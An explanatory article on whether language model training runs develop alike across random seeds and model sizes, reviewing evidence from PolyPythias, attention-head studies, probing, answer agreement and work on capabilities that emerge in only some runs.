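# How consistent neural network development is across random seeds and model sizes

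## What it means for two training runs to develop in the same way

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds useful values for the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and changing the weights slightly to reduce those errors, many thousands of times. The procedure includes random choices, so two training runs that follow the same recipe end with different weights. Researchers want to know whether the two runs still go through the same stages, pick up the same abilities at the same point in training and build the same internal mechanisms. They ask the same question about a small network and a large one that learn from the same data.

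Most of the evidence comes from small models, because repeating a large run costs too much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that studies of how performance grows with model size usually plot a single run at each size. Such a plot can't show which features result from the training recipe and which result from chance in the individual runs.

### Training a language model

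A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The Pythia models are a convenient example because their developers released the data, the settings and many copies saved during training, along with the finished networks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures below and adds new runs with different seeds.

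A run starts from random initial weights, with which the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. The computer then takes a batch of text (for Pythia, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens) and runs the model on it, so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss scores those predictions. For N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

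the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Even guessing over 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

The computer next calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each update is called a step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and it follows a schedule. In Pythia, it rises during a warm-up of roughly 2,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. A Pythia model has processed about 300 billion tokens after 143,000 steps. Steps and token counts are interchangeable measures of progress only while the batch size stays the same.

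During training, the developers saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights: one at the start, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000. This spacing limits how precisely anyone can measure timing. If an ability emerges at step 1,100 in one run and at step 1,900 in another, it first appears in both runs at the checkpoint for step 2,000.

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same seed reproduces the same choices. In these runs, the seed determines the initial weights and the contents of each batch. Pythia's training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which passages appear next to each other. Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed gives a small model and a large model initial weights with no meaningful relation to each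 other.

### Heads, circuits and grokking

The Pythia models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much attention to give each token up to that point, and passes on information from those that get the most. A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as a few heads and the weights between them, that together carry out one identifiable computation.

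The best-known example involves the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this to a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next one. The induction head uses that information to find the token that followed "cat" last time and copy it.

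Grokking is when a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on algorithmic tasks and found that some went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen cases well after overfitting. Training accuracy can't be used to predict when this will happen, because it is already at its maximum.

### Four questions in one

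Whether two runs "develop in the same way" is really four questions:

- **Whether** a structure or ability forms at all.
- In what **order** structures form.
- **When** each one forms, that is, its onset in steps or tokens.
- What exact **form** it takes.

Two training runs can acquire abilities in the same order but at different times. For example, run A might learn to copy words at step 2,000 and to translate them at step 20,000, while run B learns the same abilities at steps 5,000 and 60,000. If the timing were identical, the order would be too. Neither order nor timing can be compared for an ability that one of the runs never acquires.

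Models can differ in whether they develop induction heads at all. Olsson and colleagues found these heads in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer models, because the mechanism needs a pair of attention heads in successive layers. In larger models, too, induction heads form abruptly and early in training, and the loss curve has a small bump at that point.

Two studies compared the order in which models learn. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared three network designs at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). In all three designs, the models' predictions came to follow the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranked simple tasks by the checkpoint at which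 each model first passed 80% accuracy. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, although the absolute times varied.

That figure depends on two choices. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined onset as reaching some fraction of a model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They also tied every task that a model never mastered for last place, so part of the measured agreement may come from models mastering the same tasks, rather than mastering them in the same order.

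Form is the hardest of the four to define. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every run, but their location varied. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

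Whether these count as "the same" heads depends on the standard. Trott lists five possible standards (function, position, time of development, relations to other components and location in weight space) and regards only function as necessary. Too strict a standard would leave very little to generalize about. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position* with a claim about a single neuron, identified by its number and layer. If that neuron's role in the mechanism changes between runs or checkpoints, they argue, the claim describes an implementation detail, and a theory needs a description that stays true across runs and checkpoints.

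### Levels at which to compare runs

Each question also requires choosing a level at which to compare the runs. Loss is the easiest to compare because it is a single number per checkpoint, but that also makes it the least informative. A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt improvements on different kinds of text. Biderman and colleagues recount that these improvements become visible only when researchers break the loss down by type of example.

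Answers carry more detail, provided that researchers compare them question by question. Two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right may share anywhere from 20 to 60 correct answers. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Two models that choose the same option on 70% of questions, where chance would give 25%, have a kappa of 0.6.

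Researchers can also compare the full set of probabilities that two models assign to the next token. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) does this for the same model trained under different seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Early in training, the runs go through a phase in which they grow less alike while each keeps improving, so falling loss does not prove that runs are converging on each other.

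A network's internal representations are its activations, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, comparing outputs and comparing activations each give only a partial view. Comparing circuits goes further, because researchers must first work out which parts of the network do what.

Weights are the most misleading level at which to compare two training runs, although they look the most exact. If two neurons in a layer swap places and take their connections with them, the weights involved all move but the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^2,500 such orderings, and attention heads can trade places too. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) blended the weights of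 two separately trained models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above the average of the two originals. For Pythia at 160 million parameters, the rise was 6.28 with the raw weights and 0.18 after they aligned the models using transformations that leave each model's function unchanged. They searched for the alignment that made the blend work best, so the result shows that the two models can be lined up, which is weaker than showing that their circuits match. The rise after alignment was much larger for a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models.

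### Ten runs and their average

An average across seeds can misrepresent how individual runs develop. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 100% on a task, the first at step 4,000, the next at step 6,000, and so on up to step 22,000. The average rises by 10 percentage points every 2,000 steps, which wrongly suggests that each run improves gradually.

| Step | Runs at 0% | Runs at 100% | Mean | Standard deviation |
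|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 points |
| 7,000 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 40 points |
| 13,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50 points |
| 17,000 | 3 | 7 | 70% | 46 points |
| 23,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0 points |

None of the ten runs learns steadily, but their mean score rises by ten points every 2,000 steps, which looks like steady learning with a little smoothing. At step 13,000 the mean is 50%, a score that none of the runs ever has. The mean does correctly show the share of runs that have succeeded so far.

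The standard deviation shows that the runs disagree, and that they disagree most at the halfway point, but it is a poor guide to how their accuracies are distributed. Five runs at 20% and five at 80% have a standard deviation of 30 points, while ten runs spaced evenly from 5% to 95% have the same mean and a standard deviation of 29 points. The usual shaded band of one standard deviation around the mean would also reach 116% at step 17,000, an impossible accuracy.

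A histogram of the ten scores at step 13,000 shows the two clusters, but it would look the same if the five runs that have not yet learned the task were never going to learn it. To distinguish late runs from failed ones, one has to follow each run to the end and record its onset. Here all ten runs succeed, but their onsets vary widely, with a mean of 13,000 steps and a standard deviation of about 5,700. A simple precaution is to plot every run, with the average as a bold line on top, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) does for 50 grokking networks.

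Psychologists ran into this problem much earlier. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, the group average suggested that bees needed at least three trials to reach their final level of response, but most of the bees that responded at all did so on the second trial, after a single pairing of signal and reward. The average combined whether each bee learned, when it first responded and how stable its later responses were.

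### Three views

Van der Wal and colleagues support the view that development is repeatable, meaning that runs of the same training recipe pass through the same stages at about the same training steps, apart from a few outliers. This view mainly concerns the order and timing of the stages.

Zhao and colleagues defend the view that particular capabilities arise by chance. This view is mainly about whether a run acquires a given capability. It holds that the seed can decide this, so that outcomes are sometimes bimodal, with one cluster of successes and one of failures.

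Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks and concluded that only the general form of what they learn is fixed. On this view, similar runs learn circuits from the same family (weak universality) but not the very same circuits (strong universality). This mainly answers the question of form, but it also conflicts with the view that development is repeatable, because they found that the order of learning varies between seeds too.

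## The case that development is repeatable

The strongest version of the view that development is repeatable is that the data, architecture and training settings determine the course of a run, and the seed affects only details, such as which head in a layer does which job. If this is right, someone who had followed one run closely would know at roughly what step the next one will begin to beat chance on a test, and could learn a good deal about a large model by watching small ones.

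Testing whether development is repeatable requires many runs of the same training setup, with checkpoints throughout, and few such collections exist. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text, but they released intermediate checkpoints for only five of the runs, 28 for each. Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre, released ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues, five with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million. Each run has 610 checkpoints over 400,000 steps. Earlier attempts kept crashing, at different points in different runs, until the team moved part of the attention calculation to a more precise number format. Madaan and colleagues later trained ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each, but did not release the checkpoints.

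### Fifty runs of one recipe

PolyPythias has the most runs of any of these collections. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five Pythia model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the one existing run per size, this makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so the new runs alone provide almost 7,000 saved models.

The settings, code and text collection stay the same throughout. A new seed changes the batches as well as the initial weights, so agreement between two runs can't come merely from training on the same passages in the same order. The cost of training kept the suite's models below half a billion parameters, which is small even compared with the original Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion.

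### Benchmark scores

The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions. On four of them, models of every size scored no better than guessing, so they provide no useful evidence: the harder half of a school science test, a set of logic problems from law school entrance exams, and two tests of what a pronoun refers to. The evidence comes from the other four, which test easier school science (ARC Easy), other science questions (SciQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

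On these tasks, larger models do better, and models of the same size follow similar curves across seeds. Accuracy begins to climb at around step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it falls at every size except 410 million parameters, and it falls most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this drop to "saturation". A small model represents each token with a short list of numbers, and late in training that list becomes too short for the model to spread probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

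The decline is arguably better evidence for repeatability than the rise. Any training that works raises accuracy, but the typical run at each of four model sizes need not get worse during the same stretch of training.

How closely the runs agree in time is harder to determine, because the team saved computation by running the benchmarks on only some of the checkpoints. After step 1,000, they tested steps 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps. A run that improved sharply at step 4,000 would therefore look the same as one that did so at step 12,000. The plots also show only the median and the middle half of the seeds, which hides the best and worst runs. A separate search for outliers found two runs, both at 410 million parameters, whose loss spiked and whose accuracy fell well below that of the other seeds.

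The results on gender bias are less consistent. The models start to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and over the same period they shift abruptly towards preferring words for men. The timing is consistent across seeds, but the amount of bias measured varies widely. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from the benchmarks, which are small and contain poor items, rather than from real differences between the models. They may well be right, but they did not test this, and it would be a mistake to treat all agreement between seeds as evidence about training while blaming all disagreement on the benchmarks.

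Some evidence also suggests that larger models' scores are not always consistent across seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a study of architecture design, includes models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Their benchmark accuracy varied greatly from seed to seed, even when the data came in a fixed order, though their scores on one benchmark, HellaSwag, and their average success at predicting Wikipedia text stayed fairly stable. So models that score consistently on four benchmarks may not do so on others, and benchmark scores can vary between seeds even when the loss is stable.

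### Agreement on individual questions

Two runs with the same accuracy may be getting different questions right. To check, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance. They applied it in two ways:

- **Agreement between seeds** compares a run's answers with those of the seed 0 run at the same step.
- **Self-consistency** compares a run's answers at some step with its own answers at the end of training.

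Agreement between seeds rises to about 0.7 around step 1,000, then falls to about 0.5 by roughly step 10,000 and stays there until the end of training.

The peak in agreement at step 1,000 probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, because accuracy has only just begun to rise above chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models are all choosing the same wrong answers. Word frequency is a likely reason. In these tests, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, and a model that has learned little beyond which words are common will give the highest probability to the option made of common words. Every seed trains on the same text, so every seed learns the same word frequencies and makes the same mistakes. Ten models that always picked the option with the most common words would have a kappa of 1 without having learned any science.

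Michaelov and colleagues offer indirect support for this suggestion. They predicted the probability a model gives a word from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. At the point in training where word frequency matters most, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply. A direct check would be to count how many of the shared answers at step 1,000 are wrong, since most of them should be if the suggestion is right.

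With four options and a chance agreement of 25%, the later figure of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. If both runs get 500 of 1,000 questions right, they agree on 625, but this doesn't determine how far their knowledge overlaps. At one extreme, they get the same 500 right and differ only in which wrong answers they pick. At the other, each gets about 188 right that the other gets wrong. Their accuracy curves could be identical in either case.

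Self-consistency, a run's agreement with its own final answers, rises to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stays flat until about step 10,000 and then climbs until the end of training. At step 10,000, a run agrees with its own final answers about as well as it agrees with another seed at the same step. The seeds have reached a similar level of skill by then but have not settled on the same answers. Later training brings each run closer to its own final answers without bringing the runs closer to each other. This is consistent with the finding in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that small models never become alike again after they diverge early in training.

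BERT models show much higher agreement, though under easier conditions. Sellam and colleagues trained each model further on a specific task, then counted how often two models gave the same answer. On most tasks, they agreed around 90% of the time or more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 93.6% for models that shared the same original training run and 90.1% for models from different seeds. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with a kappa.

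Models from different seeds behaved alike on familiar material, but the gap widened on unfamiliar sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts such as matching words fail. Agreement on these pairs was 88.3% between models that shared an original run and 81.9% between models that didn't, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the original seed.

### Looking inside with probes

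Answers are the end product of a long calculation, and two runs might represent language similarly inside while differing in the answers they give. To find out, van der Wal and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a model's activations. They built probes for seven properties, ranging from grammar (parts of speech, which word depends on which) to meaning (types of name, sentiment, topic). For each property and each checkpoint, the procedure was as follows:

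1. Run labelled text through the model, without changing its weights, and record the activations for every token at every layer.
2. Combine the layers into one list of numbers per token, h = Σ αₗhₗ, where hₗ holds the activations at layer l and αₗ is the weight given to that layer.
3. Pass h to a linear classifier with weights θ, which outputs a probability for each possible label.
4. Adjust α and θ together to make the following quantity, the codelength, as small as possible:

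codelength = expected prediction error on the labels + KL(p(θ) ‖ q(θ)).

The second term in the codelength is a penalty for complexity. It measures how far the distribution p over the probe's weights differs from a simple starting assumption q, which favours weights near zero. Without this penalty, a probe could learn to produce the right labels even from random activations, so its success would not be evidence about the model. Because a more complex probe has a longer codelength, a short one means that the property is both present in the activations and easy to read.

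The researchers took three measurements from each probe. The first is its macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The second is the codelength ratio, which is the probe's codelength divided by the codelength for the same model before training. A ratio near 1 means training has not made the property any easier to read, and a ratio near 0 means it has become very easy.

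The third measurement is the subspace angle. A probe's weights pick out certain directions in activation space, and the angle measures how far those directions have turned since the previous checkpoint. An angle of 0° means the model still stores the property in the same place, and 90° means the old and new directions do not overlap.

All three measures follow a similar timetable at every model size. Probe scores and codelength ratios start to improve at about step 1,000 and are close to their final values by about step 10,000, although the smaller models' scores remain less steady. Larger models end with higher probe scores. Final codelength ratios are similar at all sizes for grammar, but for meaning they are 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models above 100 million parameters. The subspace angle rises until about step 1,000, levels off until about step 10,000 and then falls to around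 20°.

The table shows these results alongside the benchmark results. Step numbers are safer to use than the phase names "initial" and "critical", which van der Wal and colleagues apply inconsistently. They date the critical phase to steps 10,000 to 100,000 but then describe it by the learning that takes place between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

| Steps | Accuracy | Agreement between seeds | Self-consistency | Probe score | Subspace angle |
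|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Near chance | Rises to about 0.7 | Rises to about 0.5 | Near its starting level | Rises |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Rises | Falls to about 0.5 | Flat | Rises quickly | Stays high |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | Falls for a time, except at 410M | Stays at about 0.5 | Rises to the end | Mostly flat, less steady in small models | Falls to about 20° |

### What a correlation of 0.99 can prove

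To compare model sizes, van der Wal and colleagues took each measurement and joined its values for all seven properties at all checkpoints into one trajectory per model. They correlated the trajectories of every pair of sizes and averaged the results over pairs and seeds. The average correlation was 0.99 for the probe score, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. They conclude that small models strongly indicate how representations will develop in larger ones.

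Correlations this high are easy to get, because two curves that start low, rise and flatten out will usually correlate strongly, whatever produces them. Suppose two runs are scored at ten checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the one before. Run A scores 0, 0, 0, 20, 50, 80, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Run B reaches the same scores one checkpoint later, so it needs twice as many steps to reach each level. Despite this large difference in timing, the correlation between the two runs is 0.96.

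Joining the scores for all the properties into one series raises the correlation further, because some properties are easier to read than others in every model. Suppose that on an easy property, model A's score goes from 75 to 80 to 85 while model B's goes from 85 to 80 to 75. On a hard property, A's goes from 15 to 20 to 25 and B's from 25 to 20 to 15. The two models' scores move in opposite directions on both properties, but their correlation over all six values is again 0.96 because both models score much higher on the easy property.

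The subspace angle compares neighbouring checkpoints, and the interval between them doubles each time during the first 512 steps, so part of the early rise in the angle may come from the longer intervals. The angle also roughly follows the learning rate, whose schedule is the same for every model size. Either effect would make the curves of different models look alike even if the models had little else in common.

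Trott's results show that trajectories can be highly correlated and still differ in timing. In his study of heads that attend to the preceding token, the average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. But when he measured onset directly, the heads appeared somewhat earlier in larger models, and their attention rose more steeply and peaked higher. Comparing onsets is a stricter test than correlating whole curves, and it would be the natural next step for the probe results.

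The timetable in the table above doesn't depend on the correlations, so it still holds. At all five sizes, the probe scores start to move at about step 1,000 and level off at about step 10,000 for most properties. This supports the view that runs develop on a common schedule, to within a factor of roughly two, and the correlations add little further support.

Correlating models across many words at a single step is a better test because it removes the shared upward trend. Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures with six seeds each and compared the models' probabilities for the same words. From step 80 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93 at every step they checked, both between seeds and between architectures. Only one of the three architectures is a transformer, so the similarity can't come from shared attention heads. This suggests that early behaviour depends mostly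 on the task of predicting text and on the text itself.

However, those runs lasted only 4,000 steps with small batches, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is as much as a Pythia model has processed by step 1,000. Agreement between the Pythia seeds peaks at about that point and then begins to fall. Word frequency also explains most of what the models do at this stage, and it is the same for all of them.

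*Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of training on formal logic before ordinary text, also compares the internal organization of models trained from three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. For each model, it measures how similar every layer's activations are to those of every other layer. Among models with ordinary training, these patterns of similarity had an average correlation of about 0.995 between seeds. This shows that the models divide the work among their layers in a similar way, but not that a given layer holds the same information in each, since the method never compares one model's activations with another's.

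### When and where disambiguation heads form

The most detailed replication so far, *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), follows individual attention heads to study how Pythia models handle ambiguous words. "Lamb" means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb", and a model has to use the adjective to tell which. The researchers used pairs of such sentences in which people had rated how closely the two meanings were related. They measured how far apart the model's representations of the word were in the two sentences, and how well those distances predicted the human ratings. They also recorded how much attention each head paid from the noun to the adjective.

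In the original 14-million-parameter run, performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000 and was close to its final level by then. Two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the adjective over the same period. On average, disabling them removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling other heads in that layer, so these heads contributed to its performance.

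Rivière and Trott then repeated the measurements, though not the disabling experiment, on nine other seeds at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A related skill, preferring "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", also changed at similar checkpoints across seeds (steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000). But the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

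The timing result is stronger than the researchers' description of it. They write that the runs saw the same sequence of token batches, but in PolyPythias each seed has its own batches. The timing therefore stayed consistent even though both the data order and the initial weights changed. Because both changed, the layer where the head ends up can't be attributed to the initial weights alone.

However, this result is not fully independent of Trott's work on previous-token heads, which used the same nine runs and found the same split between layers 3 and 4. In the test sentences, the adjective always comes immediately before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous word can appear to disambiguate the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" in the original run, one of the two heads mostly attended to "of", which suggests it was largely attending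 to the previous word. The other head kept attending to the adjective, which is closer to real disambiguation. In the other seeds, the split between layers may partly reflect where previous-token heads happened to form.

The evidence gives a good idea of which checkpoints to examine when studying such a head in a new run of this model. It doesn't show which layer to examine, since a search confined to layer 3 would miss the head in about half of the runs.

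## The case that particular capabilities arrive by chance

Most of the evidence for repeatable development comes from scores averaged over many questions, or from simple attention heads that form in every run. Zhao and colleagues looked instead at skills that some runs acquire and others never do. They set out their argument in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) and revised the paper in February 2026 as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

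Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain emergence, the pattern in which small models fail at a task and models above a certain size suddenly succeed. Some researchers think a skill only becomes learnable at that size. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady progress until a model gets a whole answer right. Zhao and colleagues propose that, for some skills, the chance of learning the skill rises gradually with model size, but any single training run ends up either with the skill or without it.

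### How a gradual change in the odds can look like a jump

If a share p of runs succeeds at a given model size, the mean score across seeds is

mean = p × (mean score of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (mean score of failed runs).

The mode, which is the most common score, behaves differently. Suppose that failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 90%, and that the success rate rises over six model sizes:

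| Model size | Success rate | Mean score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| D | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| E | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| F | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Between sizes C and D, the mode jumps from 0 to 90% because more runs now succeed than fail. The mean rises by 18 points, as it does from B to C and from D to E.

A study that trains one run per size in effect draws one run from each row. In this example, about half of such studies would show a single clean jump, though the size at which it happens would vary between studies. In nearly all the others, the skill would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

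### Adding and counting beyond the training length

The clearest evidence comes from small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch to add numbers. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, so they computed the units before the digits that depend on a carry. Labels marked the position of each digit. The researchers trained models from 200 random seeds at each of a range of widths and depths.

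At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one, and more of them landed in the high cluster as the models grew. The most common score jumped only later, when successes outnumbered failures. Apart from the step from two layers to three, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

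Chance is only part of the explanation, since there seems to be a minimum model size below which no seed succeeds. A study with one run per size would probably overestimate this minimum, because it would tend to miss the smallest sizes at which a few runs succeed.

In a counting task, models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers had to count through 60, with 250 seeds per model size. As the models became wider, their mean accuracy fell before it rose again. The dip occurred because fewer runs succeeded (scored above 50%), while the average score of the successful runs kept improving. A drop in average performance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are worse when they do learn the task.

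### Multiple-choice questions

To test larger language models, Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters instead of pretraining dozens of copies. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They varied the share of questions in the mixture and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They report 80 seeds per mixture, although they give 20 for the larger model in an appendix.

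When questions made up 10% of the training data, the seeds again fell into clusters. The smaller model's results had more than one peak, and the larger model's accuracy had two. But the loss on the training mixture had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds. Ordinary training noise would presumably have affected that loss too, so noise doesn't explain the clusters.

This experiment is a weak substitute for repeating pretraining. All the runs started with the same earlier layers, which removes most of the variation that separate pretraining runs would have. But resetting the final layer to random values and training briefly may make failure more likely than in a normal run. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

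It is also unclear which skill some seeds gained and others lacked. MMLU tests both knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains on this test to the formatting ability. The runs in the low cluster may have kept the knowledge from pretraining but failed to relearn how to choose a letter. The outcome would still be bimodal, but the difference between the clusters would be fairly superficial.

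### Two rules for forming a question

In the third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary verb of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). Both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Both also fit every other question in the training data, so either is a valid solution to the training task.

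The hierarchical rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences like this one, where the rules differ, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and a model that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The training data also included statements that the models only had to copy. Zhao and colleagues varied how many of these had a clause embedded in the middle, a structure that encourages the hierarchical rule, and trained 80 seeds on each mixture. When 10% of the copied statements had this structure, some seeds scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all of them had it, some seeds still learned the linear rule.

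With the share of embedded sentences fixed at 90%, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent, but the seed still influenced which rule they learned.

These results are good evidence for bimodal outcomes and weaker evidence for gradual change. The mean score rose from near 0 to about 80% when the share of embedded sentences reached 10%. Since no run can score above 100%, a mean of 80% requires at least four fifths of the seeds to have moved away from the linear rule. The odds of a seed moving away from that rule therefore changed sharply here from one mixture to the next.

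### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The addition test counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, which could turn a continuous spread of accuracy per digit into two clusters of scores. If a model gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. With probability 0.99 per digit, it does so 67% of the time, and with 0.999, 96% of the time. Seeds that differed slightly in their accuracy per digit could therefore score near 0% and near 100%.

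To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. For each answer x in the test set X, they took the loss on the worst token and averaged it over all the answers:

error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ [−log p(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁)].

They used the worst token because errors are rare, so an average across the digits would hide a failure on one of them. This measure has no cut-off between right and wrong, but the addition runs still formed two clusters. The evidence for counting is less clear because the failed runs' losses were more spread out.

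On MMLU, loss, a continuous measure, separated groups of weak models that had similar accuracy when questions made up 5% of the training data. Zhao and colleagues also applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the 10% mixture, a single-peaked distribution would produce a departure this large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The test also found a significant departure in the grammar results.

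This answers the objection that thresholds in the scoring produce the clusters. However, the dip test only rejects a single peak. It doesn't establish that one group of runs has a skill that the other lacks.

### One prompt and ten seeds

The addition models were tiny, and the Qwen models shared nearly all their pretraining. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* by going back to the fifty PolyPythias runs, language models trained separately from start to finish.

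Their main test was a single prompt: a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last token missing. A model has the capability if, at its final checkpoint, it gives the missing token a higher probability than any other. The onset is the first step t at which

argmaxᵧ pₜ(y | x) = y*,

where x is the prompt, y* is the correct next token and pₜ is the model's prediction at step t.

Checking all 154 checkpoints of every run would be slow, so the researchers used a binary search. They tested the middle checkpoint, then moved to the earlier half if the model answered correctly and to the later half if it didn't. Repeating this finds the onset in about eight tests. They recorded the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. The method works only if a model never loses the capability after gaining it, which they report was true in practice.

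All ten seeds learned to copy the string at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some seeds never did. The successful seeds learned it at widely scattered points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues plot when copying began in each run but don't quantify the spread.

Ten successes out of ten do not rule out failure. If 26% of runs at that size failed, all ten seeds would still succeed about one time in twenty. The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, they kept only the seeds that solved every prompt, and their table lists seven seeds.

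Even small models quite early in training learned a simpler repetition task, in which they completed "atten-" with "tion" after seeing the word earlier in the text. Identifying the right person in a sentence about John and Mary was much harder, and most seeds at around 124 million parameters never learned it.

### How sudden and how random the onsets are

Scoring a model only on its most probable token also imposes a threshold. If one seed gives the right answer a probability of 0.31 and a wrong one 0.30, and another seed has these figures reversed, only the first counts as having the capability. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the right answer. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion essay, this probability stayed near zero for most of training in one 410-million-parameter run and then rose sharply to about 0.6.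 At least in that run, the jump was a real change in the model.
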